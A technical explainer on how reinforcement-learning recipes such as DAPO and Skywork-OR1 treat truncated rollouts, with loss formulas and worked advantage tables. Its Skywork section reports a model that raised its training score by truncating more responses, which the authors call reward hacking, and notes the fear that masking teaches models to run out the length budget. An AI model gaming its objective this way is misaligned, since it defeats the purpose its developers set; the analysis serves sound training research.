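# Masking overlong samples from the policy-gradient loss in reasoning-model training

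## How a length limit enters the training of reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and an update to the model's weights makes the successful attempts more likely. Each attempt has a maximum length. An attempt that reaches the maximum stops there, usually without an answer, and developers have to decide how to treat it. They can score it as wrong or leave it out of the update. Leaving it out is called masking, or "overlong filtering" in *DAPO* (2025), a widely cited training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong.

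### Learning from checked answers

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a short rule can grade the result. In DAPO, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and −1 otherwise. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 and 0 instead. Neither reward depends on the working. One complete attempt at a prompt is called a *rollout*, or response.

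Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training should raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of that sum is itself an average over sampled responses:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

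The policy gradient method updates the model being trained, which the field calls the policy. For each sampled response, it computes the direction in weight space that makes the response's tokens more likely, then moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the reward. The same reward applies to every token in the response, including those in both good and bad steps.

Updates based on raw rewards are noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline, an estimate of the model's average reward. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a positive advantage makes a response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves the model unchanged. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over all the responses the model might write. Those include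 responses cut off at the length limit, so this is no longer guaranteed once a recipe leaves some of them out.

GRPO, a training method that DeepSeek introduced, gets its baseline from a group of $G$ rollouts on the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

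The older method, PPO, instead uses a second network called the *critic*, which is usually another copy of the language model. The critic predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far, and it is trained to match the rewards that rollouts actually received. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified form of PPO in which the advantage is the reward minus the critic's prediction. Full PPO computes a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same one.

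### Why generation stops at a limit

Without a length limit, a model stops generating only when it produces a special end-of-sequence token, and nothing guarantees that it will do so soon. Lambert describes a hard cap on length as common practice for using hardware efficiently.

*RollPacker* (2025) profiled GRPO training of a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Generating rollouts took about 70% of each training step. Three quarters of the responses ended within 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, while the longest reached 16,000. In synchronous training, where the update needs the whole batch, every GPU waits for the last response to finish. *Seer* (2025) reports that waiting for the last responses takes nearly half of rollout time. In the traces from *BatchGen* (2026), with 256 rollouts spread over 16 GPUs, the last eight or fewer, each longer than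 40,000 tokens, took between 30% and 80% of rollout time. The update can go ahead without the unfinished responses, but then some of the training data comes from an older version of the model.

Memory is the other constraint. A plain implementation stores a score for every vocabulary entry at every position, and NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* warns that this can run a GPU out of memory on long sequences.

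The response limit reflects the compute budget and need not match how much reasoning a problem takes. It varies widely: 3,072 tokens in *PAEC* (2026), which cites computational constraints, 8,000 in the first stage of Skywork's training, 20,480 in DAPO, and 32,768 in Zhou and colleagues' coding runs.

### What a truncated rollout lacks

A *truncated* rollout is one that reached the length limit before it ended by itself. Software detects truncation by the missing end-of-sequence token. For example, *grpo_trainer.py* in Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL checks only the last token. A truncated rollout generally has no final answer either, so the checker has nothing to mark correct, even if another hundred tokens would have produced the right result.

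The share of rollouts that end this way is the *truncation rate*. It was about 10% at the start of training in PAEC, and about 40% at the start of Skywork's 8,000-token stage. He and colleagues call it the "clip ratio", which is confusing because PPO and GRPO also "clip" how far one update can move a token's probability, which is unrelated to length. TRL logs truncation as `clipped_ratio` and probability clipping as `clip_ratio`.

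A rollout can be truncated for two different reasons. One is that the reasoning was sound but needed more tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model from which Skywork's mathematics model was trained averaged about 12,500 tokens per response on AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest, with a limit of 32,000. A limit of 8,000 will truncate many ordinary responses from a model like that, though some of the 12,500 tokens may be padding.

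A response can also reach the limit because the model is stuck in a loop, repeating a line until the budget is gone. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) compares this to a lock because the chance of escape at each repetition is close to zero, so a bigger budget leads to more repetitions. How common loops are depends heavily on the model and the settings. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) uses a strict test, counting a response as looping only if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive pieces of text) appears at least 20 times. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, it reports that 76% of responses loop for a small distilled DeepSeek model and 43% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Training normally samples with more randomness, so these figures are probably a poor guide to the rate during training.

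*SEER* (2025), which presents a method for shortening reasoning and is unrelated to the rollout system of nearly the same name, tested its base model on 5,000 samples from the programming benchmark APPS. It found loops in 55.1% of the samples and truncation in 56.5%, and it attributes most of the truncations to loops. I would not assume that proportion holds in other set-ups, since it should be very different for a competent but long-winded model under a tight limit.

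 The limit itself cannot separate the two cases: both rollouts have the same length, the same missing answer and the same reward.

### Three treatments, and what masking does to the loss

Scoring truncated rollouts as wrong is the default almost everywhere. Older training with learned reward models did something similar. Unfinished answers received erratic scores, so, as Lambert recounts, practitioners scored only finished responses and penalised the rest. TRL and NVIDIA's library both offer masking but leave it off by default. DAPO uses masking because a penalty for length alone can penalise sound reasoning. A third approach applies a penalty that grows as a response nears the limit, so it also penalises correct responses that finish close to the limit.

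A toy case shows the difference between the first two. The limit is ten tokens, and each word, number and comma counts as one token. One rollout is cut off after "So the total is 12 plus 15, which makes". The next token would have been 27, the right answer. Three other rollouts on the same prompt finished.

| Rollout | Tokens | Outcome | Advantage, truncated scored as wrong | Advantage, truncated masked |
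|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | right | +1 | +1 |
| B | 7 | right | +1 | +1 |
| C | 8 | wrong | −1 | −1 |
| D | 10 | truncated | −1 | 0 |

The masked column still counts D as a failure in the group's mean, as TRL and NVIDIA do; some recipes remove it first, which changes the other three advantages. Leaving aside PPO's clipping, the loss averaged over tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_i m_i A_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

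where $m_i$ is 0 for a masked rollout and 1 otherwise, and $N$ is a number of tokens. With D scored as wrong, $N$ is 30, and the update pushes down each of D's ten tokens with weight 1/30, the correct "12" and "15" included. A third of the total weight comes from a rollout that was one token short of the answer. Had D been ten tokens of "wait, wait, wait", the same push would have been welcome. Masking removes it in both cases.

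Implementations differ on whether masked tokens still count toward $N$. If D's tokens count, $N$ stays at 30 and each token of A, B and C keeps its weight of 1/30. If they do not, $N$ falls to 20 and each remaining token's weight rises to 1/20. He and colleagues zero the advantage and divide by all tokens in the batch, including masked ones. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) drops masked responses from both numerator and denominator, and NVIDIA also counts only unmasked tokens. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the TRL documentation, describes the divisor for the DAPO loss as the number of active tokens, but TRL's source code computes that total before applying the mask, so masked tokens still count.

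When truncation is common, it matters whether the loss is divided by all tokens or only by the unmasked ones. Truncated rollouts are the longest in the batch, so at a truncation rate of 40% they hold more than 40% of the tokens. Dividing by all tokens therefore shrinks the update from the finished rollouts by more than 40% compared with dividing by the unmasked ones. Optimisers such as AdamW, which DAPO uses, largely cancel this shrinkage if it is constant. If the truncation rate varies between batches, they do not cancel it, and batches with many truncations contribute less to training.

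The original GRPO instead averages first within each response and then across responses, which would give D a quarter of the weight rather than a third. The gap is far wider with realistic lengths. In NVIDIA's example of one 10-token and one 1,000-token response, the long one supplies about 99% of the update under token averaging and 50% under response averaging. Since no rollout can be longer than a truncated one, the choice between punishing and masking matters most under token averaging. A third scheme, from the variant Dr. GRPO, divides by a fixed constant such as the response limit, so a token's weight doesn't depend on the length of its response.

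### What the choice decides

Unless the prompt mentions the length limit, a model in training has no direct access to it, and the limit influences the model through the reward. When truncated rollouts are scored as wrong, exceeding the limit is penalized like any other failure. PAEC therefore describes its limit as a possible "implicit selection pressure" against very long responses. Masking removes the direct penalty and any harm it did to sound but unfinished reasoning.

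Critics of masking fear that responses may grow longer, since masking never penalizes truncated rollouts, and that each truncated rollout takes the full computing time to generate while adding nothing to the update. They also fear that masking could teach a model to keep writing until it reaches the length limit on problems it would otherwise get wrong, because in the table a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and a truncated one has an advantage of 0.

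## DAPO's case for masking truncated responses

Libraries that offer masking usually credit it to *DAPO*, which ByteDance and its university partners released in March 2025. The team was trying to match a DeepSeek result, 47% on AIME 2024, from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Their first run, with plain GRPO, reached 30%. They attributed the shortfall to several faults in the method, including noise in the reward.

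### The noise argument

*DAPO* argues against scoring truncated responses as wrong because this can punish sound reasoning solely for its length, which may confuse the model about which reasoning is valid.

Suppose two rollouts on a geometry problem open with the same correct substitution. One finishes after 15,000 tokens and receives a reward of +1. The other spends more tokens checking its work, is cut off at the 20,480-token limit, and receives −1. Training on the first rollout makes the substitution more likely, while training on the second makes it less likely. Penalizing a response for an error in its last line also makes the correct steps before it less likely. Truncation is worse in one respect, because the penalized response may contain no mistake.

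"Noise" is a slightly odd word for the −1, because every response that reaches the limit without an answer gets that same score. If the goal is a right answer within 20,480 tokens, −1 is the correct score, and on average the updates push the model towards that goal. The score only counts as noise if the goal is to reason correctly at whatever length the problem needs. Calling the score noise therefore assumes that the limit is an accident of the training budget and that the model shouldn't learn from it. That seems reasonable if users will later run the model with a far higher limit, but much less reasonable if they will run it under the same one.

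*DAPO* also contains an observation that favours penalising overlong responses rather than masking them. In arguing for averaging the loss over tokens, the team remarks that excessively long samples often contain gibberish and repeated words. They say plain GRPO penalises those patterns too weakly, so responses grow longer and entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is) rises unhealthily. This observation and the one that favours masking can both be true of the same training run.

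The importance of the noise argument therefore depends on how many truncated responses were sound, but *DAPO* reports neither that share nor the truncation rate. One reader's notes estimate from the paper's graph that responses averaged roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens over the course of training. If that is about right, a response that reached 20,480 tokens was at least five times the average length. Some hard problems may need that many tokens, but loops and gibberish seem likelier to explain most responses of that length.

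### Six points on AIME 2024

The team trained on about 17,000 competition problems, converted so that every answer is an integer. Integer answers are easy to check, which removes another source of reward noise, where a program fails to recognise a correct answer. Each training step used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt. The team split the resulting 8,192 responses into 16 batches of 512 and updated the model on each batch in turn. They expected responses to stay within 16,384 tokens and added a penalty zone of 4,096, which gives the limit of 20,480. They also dropped the term that GRPO normally uses to keep a model close to its starting point, arguing that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from it.

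The DAPO paper then adds techniques to plain GRPO one at a time and reports the score after each addition. The scores are avg@32, the average accuracy over 32 sampled answers to each AIME question.

| Configuration | AIME 2024 (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | +2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
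| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | +8 |

Clip-Higher raises the cap on how much one update can increase a token's probability, so unlikely tokens can gain more. The token-level loss replaces GRPO's averaging within each response. Dynamic sampling discards prompts whose 16 rollouts are all right or all wrong, and draws new prompts until the batch is full.

Masking has the second-largest gain in the table, at six points. But each gain depends on what was already in place, and the team tried only one order. They added masking to plain GRPO, before anything else in the recipe dealt with length. The table therefore doesn't show what masking would add to a recipe that already had a length penalty, or how much performance the full method would lose without it.

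The order also matters because the token-level loss, which gives truncated responses the most weight, comes three rows after the mask. The mask was therefore tested when truncated responses had relatively little influence on the update, and its effect could be larger in either direction with the token-level loss.

Random variation in the sampled test answers is unlikely to explain the six-point gain, though it could easily account for the gains of one and two points. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and with 32 samples per question, each score is an average over 960 answers. At an accuracy of around a third, the standard error is at most about 1.5 points for one score and about 2.1 for the difference between two.

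However, repeating the test doesn't show whether a second training run with the same recipe would score differently, and *DAPO* reports no repeated runs or error bars. The team warns that small changes in data or settings can grow during reinforcement learning into large differences in outcome. *DAPO* also doesn't state whether each score comes from the end of a run or from its best point.

The paper's other evidence is a figure with two graphs, one of AIME accuracy during training and one of entropy. The text cites the figure as proof that filtering stabilises training and improves performance, but the caption calls the technique "Overlong Reward Shaping", the paper's name for filtering and the soft punishment together. The reader's notes on *DAPO* agree with the text, describing the curves as runs with and without filtering. They put the entropy of the unfiltered run above 4. If entropy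 is measured in nats, as is usual, a value of 4 is equivalent to choosing at random among about 55 tokens at every step, which produces text close to nonsense.

If the notes are right, the figure probably doesn't show the first two rows of the table. The team reported that entropy collapsed under plain GRPO, but in the figure's unfiltered run it grows too high. The figure most likely shows a separate comparison, made after Clip-Higher was added.

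Masking may also have helped for a different reason if some truncated responses were stuck in repetitive loops. Inside a loop, the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token at each step. Penalizing those tokens spreads their probability over the alternatives, and doing this often could raise entropy in general. Masking would prevent this even if every truncated response were worthless. The paper has no experiment that separates this explanation from the one that masking keeps sound reasoning from being penalized.

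### The soft overlong punishment

The same part of *DAPO* introduces a second technique, a penalty that the team adds to the reward for correctness. For a response $y$ of length $|y|$ it is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1, & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

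Here $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 and $L_{\text{cache}}$, the width of the penalty zone, is 4,096. A response of 16,000 tokens is below the zone and gets no penalty. At 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, the penalty is (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5, and at 20,480 it reaches −1. The last line of the formula never applies in these runs, because generation stops at 20,480 tokens.

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total reward if right | Total reward if wrong or unfinished |
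|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A right answer always beats a wrong one, since the worst score for a right answer is 0 and the best score for a wrong one is −1. But a truncated response now gets −2, where the default gave it −1. Sound reasoning that is cut off at the limit therefore scores lower than it did under the default, which the team had criticised for confusing the model. The penalty grows gradually before the limit, so a response of 17,000 tokens scores better than an equally correct one of 19,000, and training can favour the shorter one before either reaches the limit.

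Masking and penalising are therefore very different interventions, although the paper presents them under one heading. Take a group of 16 rollouts in which eight are right, four are wrong and four hit the limit, with all the finished ones under 16,384 tokens. GRPO's formula gives these advantages:

| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated scored as wrong | +1 | −1 | −1 |
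| Truncated masked, still counted in the group's mean | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Soft overlong punishment | +0.96 | −0.58 | −1.35 |

Masking removes the training pressure against truncated responses, while the punishment raises it to more than twice the pressure against an ordinary wrong answer. A model trained with masking may still learn to write shorter responses if its shorter attempts succeed more often, but only the punishment builds a preference for shorter responses into the reward.

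When the mask and the length penalty are both on, the mask cancels the penalty on truncated responses, so the penalty applies only to responses that finish inside the penalty zone. A wrong answer that ends one token before the limit scores almost −2, while a response that runs into the limit adds nothing to the update, so the longest responses are no longer discouraged.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, even a small length penalty can strongly discourage a correct answer. Suppose all 16 rollouts are right and one of them enters the penalty zone. The standard deviation is then proportional to the penalty, so the penalty's size cancels out. The long response gets an advantage of −√15, or about −3.87, whether it went 200 tokens into the zone or 4,000. Dynamic sampling prevents this by discarding groups in which every answer is right, but the configurations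 that scored 41 and 42 did not have it yet. Anyone who uses the punishment without dynamic sampling should expect this problem.

Dynamic sampling also discards groups with no correct answer. The full method therefore applies neither a mask nor a penalty on problems the model never solves, which is probably where many truncations occur.

### The best run did not use the mask

The team built DAPO on verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. The documentation for reproducing the results, verl's *Recipe* (2025), states that most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it is "somehow overlapping" with the length penalty in learning from the longest outputs. For that reason, verl's recipe leaves it out.

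The documentation credits the implementation to Yuxuan Tong and Guangming Sheng, both listed as contributors to the paper, so the correction comes from inside the project. The same note appears in the code's README, verl's *DAPO Open-Source Implementation*. The blogger kalomaze quotes the note in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* and objects that the two techniques do not overlap at all.

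The plus signs in the results table suggest that each row keeps everything above it, but according to the note, the run that scored 50 did not use the mask from the second row. The team must have dropped the mask at some point, and the paper doesn't specify where. The reason given in the note suggests that they dropped it when they added the soft punishment, though this is a guess. If so, the step from 38 to 41 measures the effect of replacing the mask with the soft punishment, and the soft punishment did better, but a three-point difference between single runs is weak evidence.

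The reproduction runs that verl lists, none of which used the mask, give some idea of how much scores vary. The run without the token-level loss and dynamic sampling scored 44, compared with 41 in the matching row of the paper. With the token-level loss added, the score was 50, compared with the paper's 42. The full method scored 52, compared with the paper's 50.

The eight-point gap in the middle comparison can't be credited to dropping the mask, because the software also differed. According to the README in the *DAPO* project's repository, the original 50 came from an internal codebase with heavy engineering changes. Still, two attempts at nominally the same recipe, except perhaps for the mask, differed by eight points, which is more than the six points attributed to masking in the table. This makes the lack of repeated runs look serious.

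Other descriptions of DAPO differ on what it includes. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists overlong filtering as one of DAPO's five components and turns masking on in a configuration meant to reproduce the paper's setting. The *DAPO* page in the manual for ms-swift, another training library, recommends using the mask and the soft punishment together. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* presents the overlong technique as a length penalty, and the project's own web page, *DAPO*, lists reward shaping among the key techniques but doesn't mention filtering.

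A later verl guide (2025) to training a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DAPO has no masking setting either. It advises developers to watch the truncation rate and warns that a rate above 10% often means the length limit is cutting off too much. When a paper reports training "with DAPO", its truncated responses may therefore have been masked, penalised, or both.

DAPO supports masking with an argument about noise and one comparison, in which the mask helped plain GRPO on one model and one contest. The paper's 50% score doesn't support masking, because it came from a run that penalised truncated responses more heavily than the default does. Researchers who copy the mask but leave out the penalty, a habit that kalomaze criticises, do the opposite of that run, which was the paper's best and used the penalty without the mask. The paper also tested the mask at only one, fairly generous response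 limit, while NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron project later compared four.

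## Skywork-OR1's comparison of two kinds of mask

In May 2025, two months after DAPO, the company Skywork AI tested masking under a much tighter length limit. It hoped to reduce the noise that truncated responses might add to training, but concluded that masking didn't help and trained all three of its released models without it. The company compared two kinds of mask. Both give truncated responses an advantage of zero, but in one kind those responses still count when GRPO computes the advantages of the others in the group. With the other kind, where they don't count, truncation rose steadily during training.

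Skywork started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long solutions of its much larger R1 model. At the start of training, the first stage's 8,000-token limit cut off about 40% of responses, so how these responses were treated affected a large part of every update.

### Finishing more often or answering better

For a prompt $x$, let $p(x)$ be the *completion probability*, the chance that the model finishes its response within the limit of $T$ tokens. Let $\bar r(x)$ be the *completed-only reward*, the mean reward of the responses that do finish. Skywork's reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, truncated responses included. Only finished responses can therefore add to the expected reward:

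$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_{|y| \le T} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = p(x) \sum_{|y| \le T} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(x)}\, r(x,y) = p(x)\,\bar r(x)$$

The third expression multiplies and divides by $p(x)$. The fraction inside it is the probability of a response given that the response finished, so the sum is the average reward of finished responses. Averaged over all prompts, this gives the identity that He and colleagues use to explain their results:

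$$J = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, p(x)\,\bar r(x)\,\right]$$

Training can raise this product by raising either factor. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts at a problem and gets 70% of the finished ones right, for an expected reward of 0.42. It could reach 0.56 by finishing 80% of its attempts at the same accuracy, or by finishing the same 60% and getting about 93% of those right. The model might reach the higher completion rate just by cutting some padding, but to reach the higher accuracy it has to get better at mathematics.

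The product rule shows how much each route is worth:

$$\nabla (p\,\bar r) = \bar r\,\nabla p + p\,\nabla \bar r$$

The first term is the pressure to finish, and it is proportional to the accuracy of finished responses. On a problem the model never solves, $\bar r$ is 0 and finishing does not raise the expected reward. The same holds for DAPO's rewards of +1 and −1, where the expected reward is $2p\bar r - 1$ if $\bar r$ is still the accuracy of finished responses.

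He and colleagues tracked both factors during the first stage of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which ran without a mask. Overall accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but over the first 100 steps most of the gain came from a steep fall in truncation. Accuracy among completed responses dropped sharply over the same steps, then began to recover slightly.

The drop looks like bad news for penalising truncation, because it suggests that the model gave up careful reasoning in order to finish. That may have happened, but there is a duller explanation for at least part of it. The responses that finish under a tight limit come disproportionately from easy problems. When truncation falls, more attempts at hard problems finish, and these pull the average down. A made-up case with two equally common problems shows the size of the effect:

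| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Overall accuracy | Completed-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% finish, 90% of those right | 30% finish, 30% of those right | 45% | 75% |
| After | 90% finish, 90% of those right | 90% finish, 30% of those right | 54% | 60% |

Completed-only accuracy falls by 15 points here, even though the model is no worse at either problem. He et al. don't break accuracy down by problem, so their curves can't show how much of the drop they report has this cause. Completed-only accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning whenever the truncation rate is changing, whether the accuracy rises or falls.

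### Two ways to remove truncated rollouts

He and colleagues meant the masks to shift training away from finishing more often and towards answering better within the limit.

Take a group of $G$ rollouts on one prompt, and let $C$ be the set of those that finished. *Mask-before* removes truncated rollouts before GRPO computes the group's mean and standard deviation:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_j : j \in C)}{\text{std}(r_j : j \in C)} & \text{if } i \in C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

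*Mask-after* first computes the mean and standard deviation over the whole group, with each truncated rollout counted as a failure, and only then sets the truncated rollouts' advantages to zero:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} & \text{if } i \in C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The masks in TRL and in NVIDIA's library are both mask-after.

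A group of eight might have three correct rollouts, two wrong ones and three truncated ones. The mean reward over all eight is 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Over the five that finished, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The table's values are calculated from the two formulas, not taken from Skywork's experiments.

| | No mask | Mask-after | Mask-before |
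|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct rollout (3) | +1.29 | +1.29 | +0.82 |
| Each wrong rollout (2) | −0.77 | −0.77 | −1.22 |
| Each truncated rollout (3) | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over the five completed | +2.32 | +2.32 | 0 |

The last row roughly measures how much the completed rollouts train the model to finish in time. All of them did finish in time, whether their answers were right or wrong, so a positive advantage makes timely endings more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Under mask-after, the three right answers outweigh the two wrong ones, for a net effect of +2.32 in favour of finishing. Under mask-before, the net effect is zero in every group, because deviations from an average sum to zero.

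Mask-after still exerts less pressure against truncation than no mask at all, because the three truncated rollouts no longer add their own −2.32. If a single weight in the model changed only the chance of finishing, and that chance were 5/8 as in this group, a small increase in the weight would raise the log-probability of each completed rollout by 3/8 of a unit and lower that of each truncated rollout by 5/8. The total pressure against truncation would then be 2.32 without a mask, 0.87 with mask-after and 0 with mask-before. Mask-after therefore keeps 3/8 of the unmasked pressure, which equals the truncation rate. It would keep about 40% at Skywork's starting truncation rate of 40%, and about 5% at a rate of 5%.

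The zero under mask-before reflects a more general result. Zhou and colleagues later proved, for an idealised version of PPO, that dropping truncated rollouts from both the baseline and the loss makes the average update follow the gradient of completed-only reward. The factor $p$ no longer appears in the objective.

Completed-only reward is an odd objective because it can rise without the model getting more answers right. Suppose a model finishes 90% of its attempts and gets 60% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 54%. If it finished only 50% and got 90% of those right, its completed-only accuracy would rise from 60% to 90%, but its overall accuracy would fall to 45%. In the group of eight, if the two wrong rollouts had run to the limit instead of finishing, completed-only accuracy would have risen from 60% to 100% with the same number of right answers.

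Mask-after leaves some incentive to run out the budget. In a group with three correct rollouts, two wrong and three truncated, a wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.77, while a truncated rollout gets 0. But the advantages of the completed rollouts sum to the number of truncated rollouts times the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the sum is positive whenever the group contains both a correct answer and a truncated rollout. The sum is smaller on harder problems. It falls from +2.32 in this group to +1.13 in a group with one correct rollout, four wrong and three truncated.

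### Groups without a signal

If all eight rollouts for a problem hit the limit, GRPO has no signal under any of the three treatments, so a penalty for truncation has no effect. The same is true if some rollouts are wrong and the rest are truncated. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups "silent" and gives their probability as $q^G + (1-q)^G$, where $q$ is the chance that a single rollout is correct.

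The chance $q$ that a rollout is correct equals the probability that it finishes within the length limit times the accuracy of finished rollouts, so a tight limit makes groups with no learning signal more common. Suppose the model finishes 10% of its attempts at a hard problem and gets 20% of those right. Then $q$ is 0.02, and about 72% of groups of 16 contain no correct rollout. Scoring truncated rollouts as wrong therefore teaches the model about its limit mainly on problems that it sometimes solves in time.

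The treatments differ when every completed rollout is correct. Suppose five rollouts are correct and three are truncated. Mask-before computes advantages from five identical rewards, so the standard deviation is zero and the group adds nothing to the policy gradient. Mask-after gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.77, which still rewards finishing. Without a mask, each truncated rollout also gets an advantage of −1.29. The model answers such a problem correctly whenever it finishes, so it can improve under the length limit only by finishing more often, and mask-before provides no training signal for that.

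### Truncation and accuracy in the ablation

He and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under each treatment. Every step used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each, which makes 4,096 responses, split into two updates. The limit was 8,000 tokens throughout, and the other settings were the same in all the runs. The paper gives the results as curves:

| Treatment | Truncation rate | Overall training accuracy | Completed-only accuracy |
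|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | fell | rose | fell sharply at first |
| Mask-after | between the other two | rose | fell sharply at first |
| Mask-before | rose steadily | fell | rose |

Completed-only accuracy improved under mask-before, as intended, but the model finished less and less often, so it gave fewer right answers in total. He and colleagues write that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking", meaning that a model scores well on its training objective in a way that defeats the purpose. The label fits the outcome, although the model didn't exploit a flaw in the answer checker. It increased completed-only reward, which mask-before had made the objective.

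Still, a net push of zero explains only why nothing held truncation down, and something else must have driven it up. There are at least two possible causes. First, when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and truncated rollouts, mask-before penalises the wrong answers more heavily than the other treatments do. On a hard problem, much of the probability those answers lose may go to responses that never finish. Second, longer checking plausibly makes a response less likely to finish but more likely to be right if it does. Completed-only reward favours such checking however much truncation it causes. The ablation can't separate these causes, and it has no data on whether the additional truncated responses contained sound reasoning or loops.

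Mask-after was in between, consistent with the single-weight calculation. Its early drop in completed-only accuracy resembled the unmasked run's, which makes sense if more hard problems were entering the completed set in both runs.

The paper's text doesn't mention repeated runs, a weakness it shares with DAPO's experiment. This matters less here because Skywork's curves for mask-before and no mask moved in opposite directions, and the formulas give a reason for them to differ. Chance probably didn't cause the divergence, though it could easily have changed its size.

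### Testing the models with a larger budget

Training accuracy under an 8,000-token limit may not show whether penalizing overlong responses damages sound reasoning, as DAPO's team feared. Any damage should be most visible when the model has room to finish, so the Skywork-OR1 team tested the trained models on AIME 2024 at a range of token budgets, averaging over 32 answers per question. At 32,000 tokens, where responses rarely hit the limit, the models from all three treatments reached the same accuracy.

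This counts against DAPO's argument, at least for this model. If training without a mask had made the model unlearn good but long reasoning, the masked models should have scored higher at 32,000 tokens. They didn't, and the unmasked model used far fewer tokens. Mask-before did no visible harm to accuracy at that length, so a user who never runs into a limit could choose that model without losing accuracy, though its responses would be longer.

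The test wasn't very sensitive. Accuracy at 32,000 tokens stayed about the same as before training under every treatment, which left little room for one treatment to beat another. Sampling noise also hides small differences. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a later NVIDIA paper, reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points for avg@32 scores on this contest, so a real gap of two or three points between models could look like a tie.

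He and colleagues suggest that mask-before may have failed to improve accuracy at 32,000 tokens because more truncation left fewer usable rollouts in each batch. This is probably part of the reason. Under mask-before, a group is usable only if its completed rollouts include at least one right and one wrong answer, and such groups become rarer as truncation rises. Skywork's recipe also drops groups in which every advantage is zero. The paper doesn't include a run that tests this explanation by sampling extra rollouts to keep the number of usable ones constant. A smaller batch also wouldn't explain why truncation rose.

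*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* challenges the result at 8,000 tokens. It found a notable benefit from masking at the same limit with a different starting model.

### Whether penalising truncation stunts later reasoning

Penalising truncated responses for hundreds of steps could also teach a model to keep its reasoning short, even when it later has a larger token budget. Skywork's training schedule partly tests this, because the mathematics model was trained with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens in turn, always without a mask.

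The first stage lasted 740 steps. At a test limit of 32,000 tokens, the model's average response on AIME 2024 fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with comparable accuracy. More than half of the original tokens were therefore unnecessary on these problems, so the first stage probably did not mostly punish necessary reasoning, though accuracy may well have fallen on some problems and risen on others.

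When the limit rose in the later stages, responses grew longer again and accuracy increased. The finished model scored 69.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5% for the model it started from. The penalty under a short limit therefore didn't lock the model into short responses, though the model might have ended up better still without the 8,000-token stage.

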